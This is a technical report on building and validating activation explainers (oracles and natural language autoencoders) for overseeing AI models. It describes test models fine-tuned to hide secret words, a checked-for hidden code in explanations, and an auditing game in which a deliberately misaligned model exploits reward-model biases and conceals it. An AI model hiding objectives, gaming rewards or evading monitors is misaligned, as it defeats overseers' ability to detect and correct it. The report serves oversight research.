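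Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case of the first kind. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Explanations that only repeated the text could not have given it that advantage. But the extra inference might have happened in the verbalizer rather than the target. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might learn nothing from these explanations that the stronger model couldn't infer from the text.

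### Knowledge that belongs to the explainer

An explainer is a language model and can answer from what it learned in training. In the currency example, it needs only to recover the name of the country. To separate the explainer's knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with six attributes each, such as country of origin and favourite food. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people, gave it prompts about them, and then asked an explainer that had no access to the biographies about the attributes.

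There are three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so a person with a Spanish name might come from Spain. The shuffled version assigns the attributes at random, and the fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes.

| Version | Country: text only | Country: LatentQA | All six attributes: text only | All six attributes: LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 72% | 15.2% | 32.7% |
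| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% doesn't by itself show that the explainer read the activations, because the attributes in that test fit the names. When the explainer was given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the facts that model had learned.

Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the explainer on the fantasy facts and giving it activations from a Llama model that had not been trained on them. An explainer that reported only what the Llama model had learned would have scored zero, but this one got 12 to 45% right, depending on the attribute. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those used invented words that only the explainer had learned.

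Karvonen and colleagues addressed this challenge with their activation oracles. The original PersonaQA data was not public, so they made a shuffled version with 100 people and gave the fine-tuned models only the prompt "My name is" and a name. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five people, so a blind guess would be right about 3 to 5% of the time. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although it did about as well with less varied training data.

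The highest achievable score is unknown. In a related dataset, linear probes scored only about 25%. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not hold the facts in a stable form. An accuracy of 14% is too low for an overseer to rely on a single answer, but it would be hard to reach without some information from the target's activations.

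In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that explainers can read facts from a target's weights. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, each copy to conceal a different word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave all three copies the same prompt, which contained none of these words, and used an NLA trained on the original model to explain the copies' activations. The explanations included the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the prompt nor what the verbalizer learned in training can explain the difference, because both were the same for all three copies.

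Checking the other words is essential. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar test in which an NLA explained how a fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's. For one Qwen model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for copies that were hiding some other word. Without that comparison, the copy that was hiding "book" would have seemed unusually easy to read.

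### Tests on safety-relevant tasks

Fine-tuned secrets make convenient tests because the answer is known and absent from the text. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tried the released Qwen3 oracles on problems closer to what an overseer would ask about. In three tasks, they arranged things so that recovering the text would not help:

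- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem.
- The oracle had to recognise when the target had changed its answer to please a user, from reasoning that never mentioned the user's preference.
- The oracle had to say what was confusing the target about a logic puzzle with a key fact missing.

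The oracles did no better than chance, or barely better, on all three tasks. The repeated numbers are what we would expect from an explainer that has learned which answers are common but can't read the correct one from the activation. The oracles did better on a fourth task, explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course. But when Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning, they found that the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from nearby text. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge.

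Some of these results depend on how the researchers ran the test. Bauer and colleagues traced much of the failure on user-pleasing answers to the oracles' bias towards "No", which hid a usable signal. They also found that the original oracle explained a change of course better when given more activations. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored when it answered the same question from the full text. Jakkli and colleagues also found some signal, for instance in detecting slight tampering with a model's activations before it affected the text, and they consider the oracles' limitations fixable.

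A harder test is whether a tool helps someone who already has the whole transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. They knew the right answers from running the edited prompts. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either of the two target models or any of the three model families used as the agent.

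The tools changed the agents' predictions, but the improvements were offset by new errors. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This test is demanding because an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

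### Controls for each kind of false success

Each control holds something constant, and that determines which explanations of a good score it can rule out.

| Control | Exposes guessing from the question? | Exposes text inversion? | Exposes the explainer's own knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation | Yes | No | Only if the question is enough to prompt it |
| Activation swapped with another example's | Yes | No | No |
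| Same tokens, different earlier text | Yes | Only if it relies on nearby tokens | No |
| Text-only model trained on the same task | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both models know the same things |
| Same text, differently fine-tuned targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing the activation takes the least work, and Jakkli and colleagues want it to become a standard check. But it can give an explainer a kind of input that was absent from its training, so a poor score may only reflect the unfamiliar input. Training a separate model without activations avoids this problem. Swapping in another activation also keeps the input looking normal, but the developer should take it from an example with the same question and a different answer. Otherwise the explainer could be right by accident.

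Bauer and colleagues' test suite includes a stricter version, which takes activations from identical tokens that follow different passages and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers the tokens it was pointed at would fail because it would give the same answer each time. But an oracle that reconstructs the earlier passage would still pass, because a token's activation carries information about the text before it.

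When a swap test was one of several rewards in reinforcement learning, the oracle improved on some evaluations and got worse on others. An answer can change with the activation and still be wrong, so sensitivity alone is a poor thing to optimise.

The text-only model is the most direct comparison for monitoring. It receives everything the target had read up to that point, but no activations, and trains on the same questions and answers. Since it starts as a copy of the target, it may compute much the same activations itself. Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once, early in their project, and found that the text-only model performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to consider it strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would add little to a monitor that can already read the transcript. An auditor could still use an oracle to check whether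 a particular activation contains a particular fact, or to find out what fine-tuning has changed in a model whose text looks normal.

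## What happens to explanations as explainer training goes on

Nobody appears to have compared two checkpoints from the same explainer training run, one picked by loss and the other by generated text, as Chang and colleagues did for maths models. Some explainer developers simply use loss. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which used one explainer for several target models, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy. The page for *oracle-lens-ao-checkpoints*, a public set of activation oracles, lists validation cross-entropy every 200 steps but no score for generated text.

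Less direct evidence comes from researchers who changed an explainer's training, or trained it for longer, and examined what it wrote. Better training scores usually came with more informative explanations. But some explainers with good scores wrote worse prose, kept making false claims or ignored the question.

### Token prediction and AObench

Bauer and colleagues found that activation oracles improve very predictably at their main training task, predicting nearby words. But the researchers warn that a falling loss doesn't always mean a more capable oracle, because the oracle may only be learning surface statistics of the text. They offer this warning as practical advice, not as a measured result.

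A mixed validation set could hide the problem. Suppose 80% of the tokens come from ordinary text and 20% from answers to questions. If the loss falls by 0.05 nats per token on the text and rises by 0.15 on the answers, the overall loss still falls by 0.01.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests, to measure capability directly. In one, the oracle predicts what the target model would answer if someone interrupted its reasoning. Others check whether the oracle can tell that the target is about to change course, whether it invents details, and whether its descriptions are specific enough to be proved wrong. They adjust the combined score for chance, so guessing should earn about zero.

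They started from the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues and changed one part at a time, training every oracle on 50 million tokens.

| Change to the original recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Better questions and answers | 0.310 |
| Token prediction on the target's own writing | 0.274 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and generated the better questions about the second part. These questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possibly answerable from its activations. For token prediction, the team replaced web pages with text the target had written, because predicting the next words of a web page may require little information about the target's internal reasoning.

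Loss couldn't have ranked these recipes fairly, because changing the reference answers changes the entropy floor. Most of the gain on AObench appeared within the first 10% of training, so a long decline in loss after that may bring little benefit.

AObench scores can also be misread. When the team introduced the new questions, the oracle at first appeared to hallucinate more. They think this was because it made more specific claims, which a judge can mark as false more easily than vague ones. After that, its score for avoiding hallucinations rose steadily from 68.8% to 84.6%. Its specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205 over the whole series of changes. A developer who looked only at hallucinations might have rejected the new questions at the first step.

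Bauer and colleagues have published conflicting accounts of another change, which gives the oracle activations from several layers at once. According to their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, this reduced training loss but did not lead to substantial gains on later evaluations, which would be a clear case of loss misleading a developer. However, the full paper reports that using five neighbouring layers raised the AObench score by 0.05, with the largest gains on detecting differences between models.

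The full paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract calls its negative result preliminary, so the team may have changed the set-up or the evaluation afterwards. They may also have described a similar result differently, since 0.05 is a modest gain and the paper calls its capability improvements marginal. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 alone added 0.025, and the paper attributes most of the benefit to choosing a good single layer.

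Injection strength, which is how strongly the activation is added to the oracle's own vector, is another setting whose effects loss might miss. Doubling it raised the overall AObench score only slightly, but raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. The oracle-lens developers found that validation loss hardly changed over a 64-fold range of scales, and they advise against adjusting the scale for each run. Their oracles receive activations differently, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a developer who tuned this setting by loss alone wouldn't know whether it affected hallucinations.

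### Natural language autoencoders during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked three natural language autoencoders, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, through reinforcement learning and graded their explanations at different stages. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE, the measure of how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation, by about the same amount.

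| Measure | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| FVE | Rises from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 |
| Five tests of known information | Improve, some only slightly |
| Writing quality | Falls steadily |
| Rate of false claims about the input text | Stays high and roughly flat |

The five tests use situations where the researchers can say in advance what an activation should contain. On one of them, a classification test, the Opus 4.6 explainer improved only from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the whole input would probably do well on all five, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing explainers with each other.

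Higher FVE went with more informative explanations within each run, but it was a poor guide to informativeness across runs. The Opus 4.6 explainer had the lowest FVE throughout but the best results on four of the five tests. Differences between the target models make this result hard to interpret, but it resembles O'Neill and colleagues' finding that loss didn't rank models from different families correctly.

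Even within a run, a specific piece of information may not become steadily easier to find. In an experiment with a model trained to hide an objective, mentions of that objective generally became more common but spiked halfway through training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know why.

### Why FVE can also mislead

FVE's one major advantage over likelihood is that the reconstructor works from text the verbalizer has generated freely, at a temperature of 1, so errors that build up during generation can lower the score. But the score still depends on what the reconstructor can do with the text, and the reconstructor may not read it as a person would.

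Suppose the verbalizer writes $z$ and the reconstructor turns it into $R(z)$. Now let $s$ be any reversible way of rewriting texts, such as swapping the words "Russian" and "Polish". If the verbalizer applies $s$ to everything it writes and a new reconstructor $R'$ undoes the swap, then

$$R'(s(z)) = R\big(s^{-1}(s(z))\big) = R(z)$$

The swap leaves the rebuilt activation and the FVE unchanged, but an overseer would read the wrong nationality every time. Likelihood on correct reference texts would penalise the swap, so giving up likelihood also removes something that ties words to their ordinary meanings.

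The supervised warm start ties explanations to readable text at the beginning of training. In early experiments without it, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs produced garbled text even though FVE increased. A developer choosing among those checkpoints by FVE would have picked the later, unreadable ones. The final method also includes a KL penalty, which in reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself.

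The researchers checked whether their finished explainers were using a hidden code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and then measured FVE again. FVE dropped only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. A code that consistently swapped two nationalities might survive some of these changes, but tests with known answers could detect it.

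Rewriting explanations to make them coherent lowered FVE much more, and this gap may have grown late in training. The rewriting removed contradictory claims, so the reconstructor got some of its information from passages a careful editor would cut. Developers who edit explanations before showing them to overseers should check what the edits remove.

Two explainers can have the same FVE but differ in writing quality. The reward originally used a logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered some other results, but at the same FVE the writing was substantially better and more coherent.

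It is less clear why false claims didn't become rarer. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so we might expect the reward to favour true claims, but the difference was noisy for individual explanations. Dingeto also describes cases where reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. The reward then favours keeping that claim, since FVE "compares vectors rather than claims" (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

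### More pretraining did not always make a better oracle

A checkpoint can also serve as the starting point for another explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took four checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer and fine-tuned each one on the LatentQA data to make an oracle that answers questions. All four oracles did better than one made from a copy of Opus 4.6 with no earlier training on activations. But the warm-start checkpoint sometimes produced a better oracle than checkpoints with more reinforcement learning.

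FVE was therefore not a reliable way to choose a starting point, just as current accuracy wasn't for Kang and colleagues' maths models.

The comparison models had a simpler pretraining task, in which they learned to reproduce between 1 and 50 of the tokens before a given activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on 16,000 to 3 million sequences and then fine-tuned them on the same questions. The resulting oracles often did about as well as those built from NLAs and took less computing power to train.

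On one evaluation, however, the oracles pretrained on two and three million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. Training on questions had not overridden what they had learned in pretraining. A developer watching only the pretraining loss would probably have seen no reason to stop earlier. One who also checked a narrow set of generated answers could still have missed the problem, because it appeared on just one evaluation.

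Mixing the tasks may reduce this risk. When Bauer and colleagues trained on one task after another, their oracles forgot the tasks missing from the current stage. They recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks. The right order is still uncertain. They also tried a first stage of mostly token prediction followed by a second of mostly questions, with no meaningful improvement.

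### Where loss and text scores agree

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* provides the best evidence in favour of loss. Its adapter converts one activation from the target model into 64 vectors, which a second model, the decoder, processes as if they were words. Training starts with reconstructing the source text and continues with about 950,000 questions and answers. The researchers tested each explainer on 1,500 questions and compared its answers with reference answers, using ROUGE-L for wording and BERTScore for meaning.

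The table shows four decoders of different sizes, all explaining Llama-3.1-8B.

| Decoder | Validation loss | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.917 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.639 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.563 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.505 | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Loss ranks the decoders in the same order as ROUGE-L. BERTScore reverses only the two middle decoders, whose BERTScores differ by 0.001. (The paper's text describes the 8B decoder as worse than the 4B one on every text score, but its table shows this only for BERTScore.) In another comparison, with one decoder and four target models, loss gives the same order as both text scores.

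Forgetting also showed up in the loss, but only when the researchers measured loss separately for each type of question. They took an explainer trained on classification and summary questions and trained it further on factual questions alone. On the original types of question, loss rose from 2.03 to 2.25 and BERTScore fell from 0.31 to 0.20. The overall loss still fell from 2.24 to 1.96, because the gains on factual questions outweighed the decline on the original types. Training on all the questions together avoided most of the forgetting and reduced the overall loss to 1.84.

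Training and validation loss fell steadily for explainers reading any of six layers of Qwen3-4B, but those reading middle-to-late layers generally wrote better answers. Falling loss therefore showed that an explainer was learning, but not how good its answers would become. Text scores generally improved as the number of training questions grew from 200,000 to 951,000. Skipping the reconstruction stage raised the loss and lowered the text scores.

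Most of these explainers differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints do. The closest to a fine-grained test is a comparison of eleven adapter designs. Excluding ties, the design with the lower loss had the higher BERTScore in 38 of 51 pairs (75%). Among the nine designs with losses within 0.02 of each other, this held in 19 of 32 pairs (59%). Some designs also used different training settings, and many of the BERTScore differences are small enough to be noise. Even so, the drop from 75% to 59% is what range restriction would predict.

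None of these comparisons tests checkpoint selection, because the researchers had already picked the lowest-loss checkpoint from each run. Another checkpoint from the same run might have produced better answers.

The text scores also have a weakness because, like the loss, they use reference answers. Two language-model judges compared a sample of answers with the source text and found many more errors in details than in topics. On factual questions, 64 to 70% of answers scored at least 3 out of 5 for topic, but only 24 to 30% did for detail. One source described Syria withdrawing and redeploying its security forces in Lebanon. The explainer wrote that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp, which shares several words with the reference but gets the event wrong.

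### Preference training with AVPO

Zhao and colleagues, from the same research group, trained their inverter on the quality of what it writes. In their method, AVPO, preference training follows ordinary likelihood training and works like this:

1. The inverter writes eight reconstructions for the same activation.
2. A separate model reads each reconstruction and answers one question about the gist of the source text and one about a detail. A judge grades the answers against the source.
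3. The score combines those grades with a measure of how many names and numbers match the source.
4. If the best and worst reconstructions differ by more than 0.2, they become a training pair. A highly repetitive text can't be the preferred one.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one.

For an activation $h$, with better text $z^+$ and worse text $z^-$, the DPO loss is

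$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the inverter being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the round, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the inverter close to the copy.

The table shows results for a Qwen3-4B inverter explaining Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score is the average of the gist and detail scores, which each range from 0 to 1. A text counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

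| Stage | Overall score | Repetitive texts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.389 | 1.5% | 29 words |
| One round of DPO | 0.472 | 10.8% | 41 words |
| Four rounds of DPO | 0.624 | 36.6% | 48 words |

Before DPO, the inverter did worse than an activation oracle (0.423) and a LatentQA explainer (0.475) trained on the same source texts. After four rounds of DPO, it did much better than both. In a separate test with five random seeds, one round of DPO raised the gist score by 0.089 on average and the detail score by 0.070, with little variation between seeds.

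Some of the gain may be specific to the judge, because Qwen3-32B provided both the training rewards and the test grades. But scores from a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also improved when an inverter built on Llama itself explained harmful requests unlike the training data. The inverter's score for recovering the user's intent rose from 0.64 to 0.77. The improvement wasn't uniform, since the same inverter did worse on patients' age and sex.

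Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from DPO or just from better training texts. In these experiments, Qwen3-4B explained its own activations, and each method had one round of training.

| Training after the likelihood stage | Gist | Detail | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.424 |
| Likelihood training on the preferred texts | 0.257 | 0.344 | – |
| DPO, combined score | 0.334 | 0.403 | – |
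| DPO, gist score only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.348 |
| DPO, BERTScore only | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.423 |

Likelihood training on the preferred texts barely helped. One likely reason is that it raises the probability of good texts without directly penalising any particular bad one, whereas DPO compares good texts with bad ones.

The BERTScore results weaken the case for selecting checkpoints by loss in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. Training on the gist score made the reconstructions more useful for answering questions, even though their BERTScore fell from 0.424 to 0.348. A developer choosing by BERTScore would have kept the less useful inverter. Agreement between loss and BERTScore therefore doesn't establish that the checkpoint with the lowest loss is the most informative explainer.

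Preference training needs a judge that can recognise a good explanation. Bauer and colleagues also tried DPO on their oracles, but the results were unstable and the oracles often collapsed into a narrow range of outputs. They had trouble getting a language model to label good and bad answers correctly, even with detailed instructions. Judging was easier for Zhao and colleagues, because their judge could check each answer against the source text. Fewer than 1% of the texts their inverters produced were identical to the text for another input. But a reward for recovering the source text encourages text inversion.

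Zhao and colleagues chose the number of DPO rounds by validation performance because repetition increased with each round. The checkpoint they chose still wrote repetitively more than a third of the time. They consider some repetition tolerable if the information survives, but sometimes information is lost. When the Llama-based inverter explained Wikipedia passages, one round of DPO lowered its detail score. About 13% of its texts had become highly repetitive, and those texts accounted for roughly 70% of the drop.

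## How to select and validate an explainer for oversight

A developer who can't rely on loss, FVE or any single text score still has to choose a checkpoint. The procedure below combines evidence from explainers, chat assistants and maths models, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Decide how overseers will use the explainer: which activations they will read, what they will ask, which decoding rule the tool will use, and what a missed problem or a false alarm would cost.
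2. Collect activations with known answers. Set some aside for a final test, keeping all items from the same source text together.
3. Use loss, calculated separately for each training task, to find and discard failed runs.
4. Have each remaining checkpoint explain the held-out activations, and run a blind baseline on the same items.
5. Subtract the baseline's score, and score correctness, specificity and false claims separately.
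6. Keep the last checkpoint unless another is clearly better.
7. Freeze the checkpoint, prompts, decoding rule, cut-offs and grader.
8. Test the frozen explainer on the items set aside, then on new tasks and target models.

### Failed runs and known answers

Loss is easy to compute and can reveal runs that went badly wrong, such as those O'Neill and colleagues trained with too high a learning rate. But if a run repeats its data, a rising loss may reflect only overconfidence, so the developer should read some generated explanations before discarding the run. When choosing between the remaining checkpoints, the developer should ignore small differences in loss.

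Some known answers come from experiments on the target model. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the misleading mark. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA explanation whether the mark had influenced Qwen.

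The known answers should cover several tasks, because further training can help with one and hurt another. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLA runs through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Results on every evaluation improved a great deal in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations generally got better at revealing secret words but worse at identifying a book's historical period, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. The developer should therefore give the most weight to the tasks closest to the intended use.

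A good explainer may still score low if the activations lack the information it needs. Scores on the misleading-mark test stopped improving after 100 steps, and changes to the training recipe didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

The blind baseline shows how much of a score an explainer could get without the activation. If the baseline gets 70% of answers right, an explainer that gets 76% has gained 6 points out of a possible 30. Subtracting the same baseline from every checkpoint's score doesn't change their order, but it shows whether any of them is worth using. Swap tests can check whether a checkpoint's answers depend on the activation.

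Correctness, specificity and false claims need separate scores because improving one can harm another. Suppose one checkpoint makes one true claim per explanation and no false ones, while another makes four true claims and two false ones. An auditor looking for leads may prefer the second despite its false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing encountered this trade-off when they rewarded an NLA for claims that a judge could verify. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Applying it only for a final 50 steps made checkable claims more accurate with little other harm, although the explanations became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

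One way to test specificity is a line-up, in which a monitor uses the explanation to pick the true account from several alternatives. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an explanation with false claims can still help if its true claims distinguish the accounts. A line-up therefore can't replace a count of false claims.

### How many items a comparison needs

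Checkpoints should explain the same items so that the developer can compare them item by item. Suppose two checkpoints differ on 20% of items. One is right and the other wrong on 11.5%, and the reverse is true on 8.5%, which gives a gap of 3 points. If $q$ is the share of items on which they differ and $\delta$ is the gap, the standard error over $n$ independent items is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q-\delta^2}{n}}$$

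With these numbers, the gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 850 items. Even then, the measured gap would fall below the threshold about half the time. Developers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The sample-size formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, becomes

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{q-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

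which gives about 1,700 items. The table shows other gaps, again for checkpoints that differ on 20% of items.

| True gap (points) | Items for 1.96 standard errors | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 150 |
| 5 | 300 | 620 |
| 3 | 850 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 7,700 | 15,700 |

Comparing the checkpoints item by item requires far fewer test items. If the developer tested them on different items and their true accuracies were 60% and 63%, each checkpoint would need about 4,100 items for the same power.

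Ten questions about one transcript provide less information than ten questions about ten transcripts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Collecting more texts is therefore usually better than asking more questions about each one. Developers often overlook such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

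Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested. It is safer to draw several explanations per activation and average their scores.

A few hundred items are enough to reject a much worse checkpoint, but few explainer developers will have the 15,700 needed to distinguish two checkpoints that are one point apart. This is another reason to keep the last checkpoint by default. Chang and colleagues could not show that any selection rule did better.

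### The best score is partly luck

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average exceed the true score $\mu$ by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] - \mu \approx 1.54\,\sigma \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

The winner would also appear to beat the last checkpoint by about 3 points, because the last checkpoint isn't chosen for its score. With 50 checkpoints, the inflation would be 4.5 points. Scoring every checkpoint on the same items reduces the inflation, because a hard set of items lowers all the scores together. If the errors in the scores had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation for ten checkpoints would be 1.5 points.

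Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect in simple classifiers. In one experiment, they tuned a classifier's settings on small artificial datasets. Its estimated error kept falling, but its true average error began to rise after 30 to 40 tuning steps.

Cawley and Talbot also tested choosing settings on all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Compared with choosing the settings separately within each training set, this made the error look too low on all 13 benchmarks. On a thyroid dataset, the estimate was 3.7% instead of 4.3%. They found the bias was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

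The chosen explainer therefore needs a new score on items that weren't used to choose it. The same applies to prompts. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tasks and chose between them using separate validation prompts.

Comparing many checkpoints also produces more false winners. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A developer can check for noise by entering the same checkpoint twice with different random seeds, since any difference between the two scores is noise.

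### Misses and false alarms

The best checkpoint also depends on which errors cost more. Suppose a monitor reads explanations of 10,000 transcripts, and in 100 of them the model is secretly trying to mislead a grader. Two invented checkpoints give these results:

| | Checkpoint K | Checkpoint L |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | 495 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 55% |
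| Overall accuracy | 95% | 99.1% |

L has the higher accuracy, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. If $\pi$ is the share of transcripts with a problem, $m$ the miss rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate, and $c_m$ and $c_f$ the costs of each error, the expected cost per transcript is

$$\pi\,m\,c_m + (1-\pi)\,f\,c_f$$

K is the better choice when a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If checking a false alarm takes ten minutes, K is better when catching one more problem is worth more than about two and a half hours of checking.

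Which checkpoint is better depends on how common problems are. If half the transcripts had a problem, K would be better unless a false alarm were about seven times as bad as a miss. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad transcripts can therefore favour the wrong checkpoint for monitoring transcripts that rarely have problems. The developer should measure the two error rates separately and then combine them using a realistic estimate of $\pi$.

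### New tasks and target models

Overseers will probably use an explainer on models and questions that were not in the selection set. There is some evidence that explainers transfer to fine-tuned copies of their target models. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were trained without activations from fine-tuned models, but on one task they had a 59% success rate at identifying hidden instructions that the target was following, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Torrielli and colleagues also recovered secret words from fine-tuned copies without retraining the verbalizer. These results don't establish that an explainer will work on a different base model.

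An explainer's tests may not transfer to a new target model, even if the explainer does. Bazzani and Mossing's questions about a writer's native language suit Qwen3-8B because it can't reliably answer them from the text. They would be a poor test of an explainer for Claude Opus 4.8, which is much better at answering them from the text. The developer should first check what each new target can already answer.

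The final test should also use the token positions that overseers will read. Explaining every position takes too long, since the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens for each activation. Torrielli and colleagues analysed 4.7 million explanations from tests of prompt injection and concealment. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of positions, chosen mainly by their place in the chat format, achieved 95.8% of the success rate of explaining them all. A developer who uses a rule like this to choose positions should freeze it together with the explainer.

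### An auditing game with a known secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an auditing game to test whether NLAs help an auditor discover something new. Other researchers had deliberately misaligned the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

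The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the target's training data. Both interpretability tools were trained only on generic data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list odd behaviours.

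| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% |
| All of it | Wins rose |
| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because search alone worked well |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours auditors found, but they helped auditors connect those behaviours to a common cause.

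Even with an NLA, at least 85% of the audits without training data failed. The successful audits also depended on choosing a good layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use.

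The target had also read documents that described its secret. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. The game doesn't show that an NLA would reveal a motive that developed without such documents. An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe, since most of these audits missed a motive that was there.

Choosing between checkpoints with auditing games also takes many audits. Detecting a difference between win rates of 12% and 15% with 80% power would take about 2,000 independent audits per checkpoint. Auditing games are more useful for comparing a finished explainer with having no explainer.

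Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until its grades matched theirs. One adjustment gave credit for evidence from the target's internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. They then froze the grader and applied it to every run.

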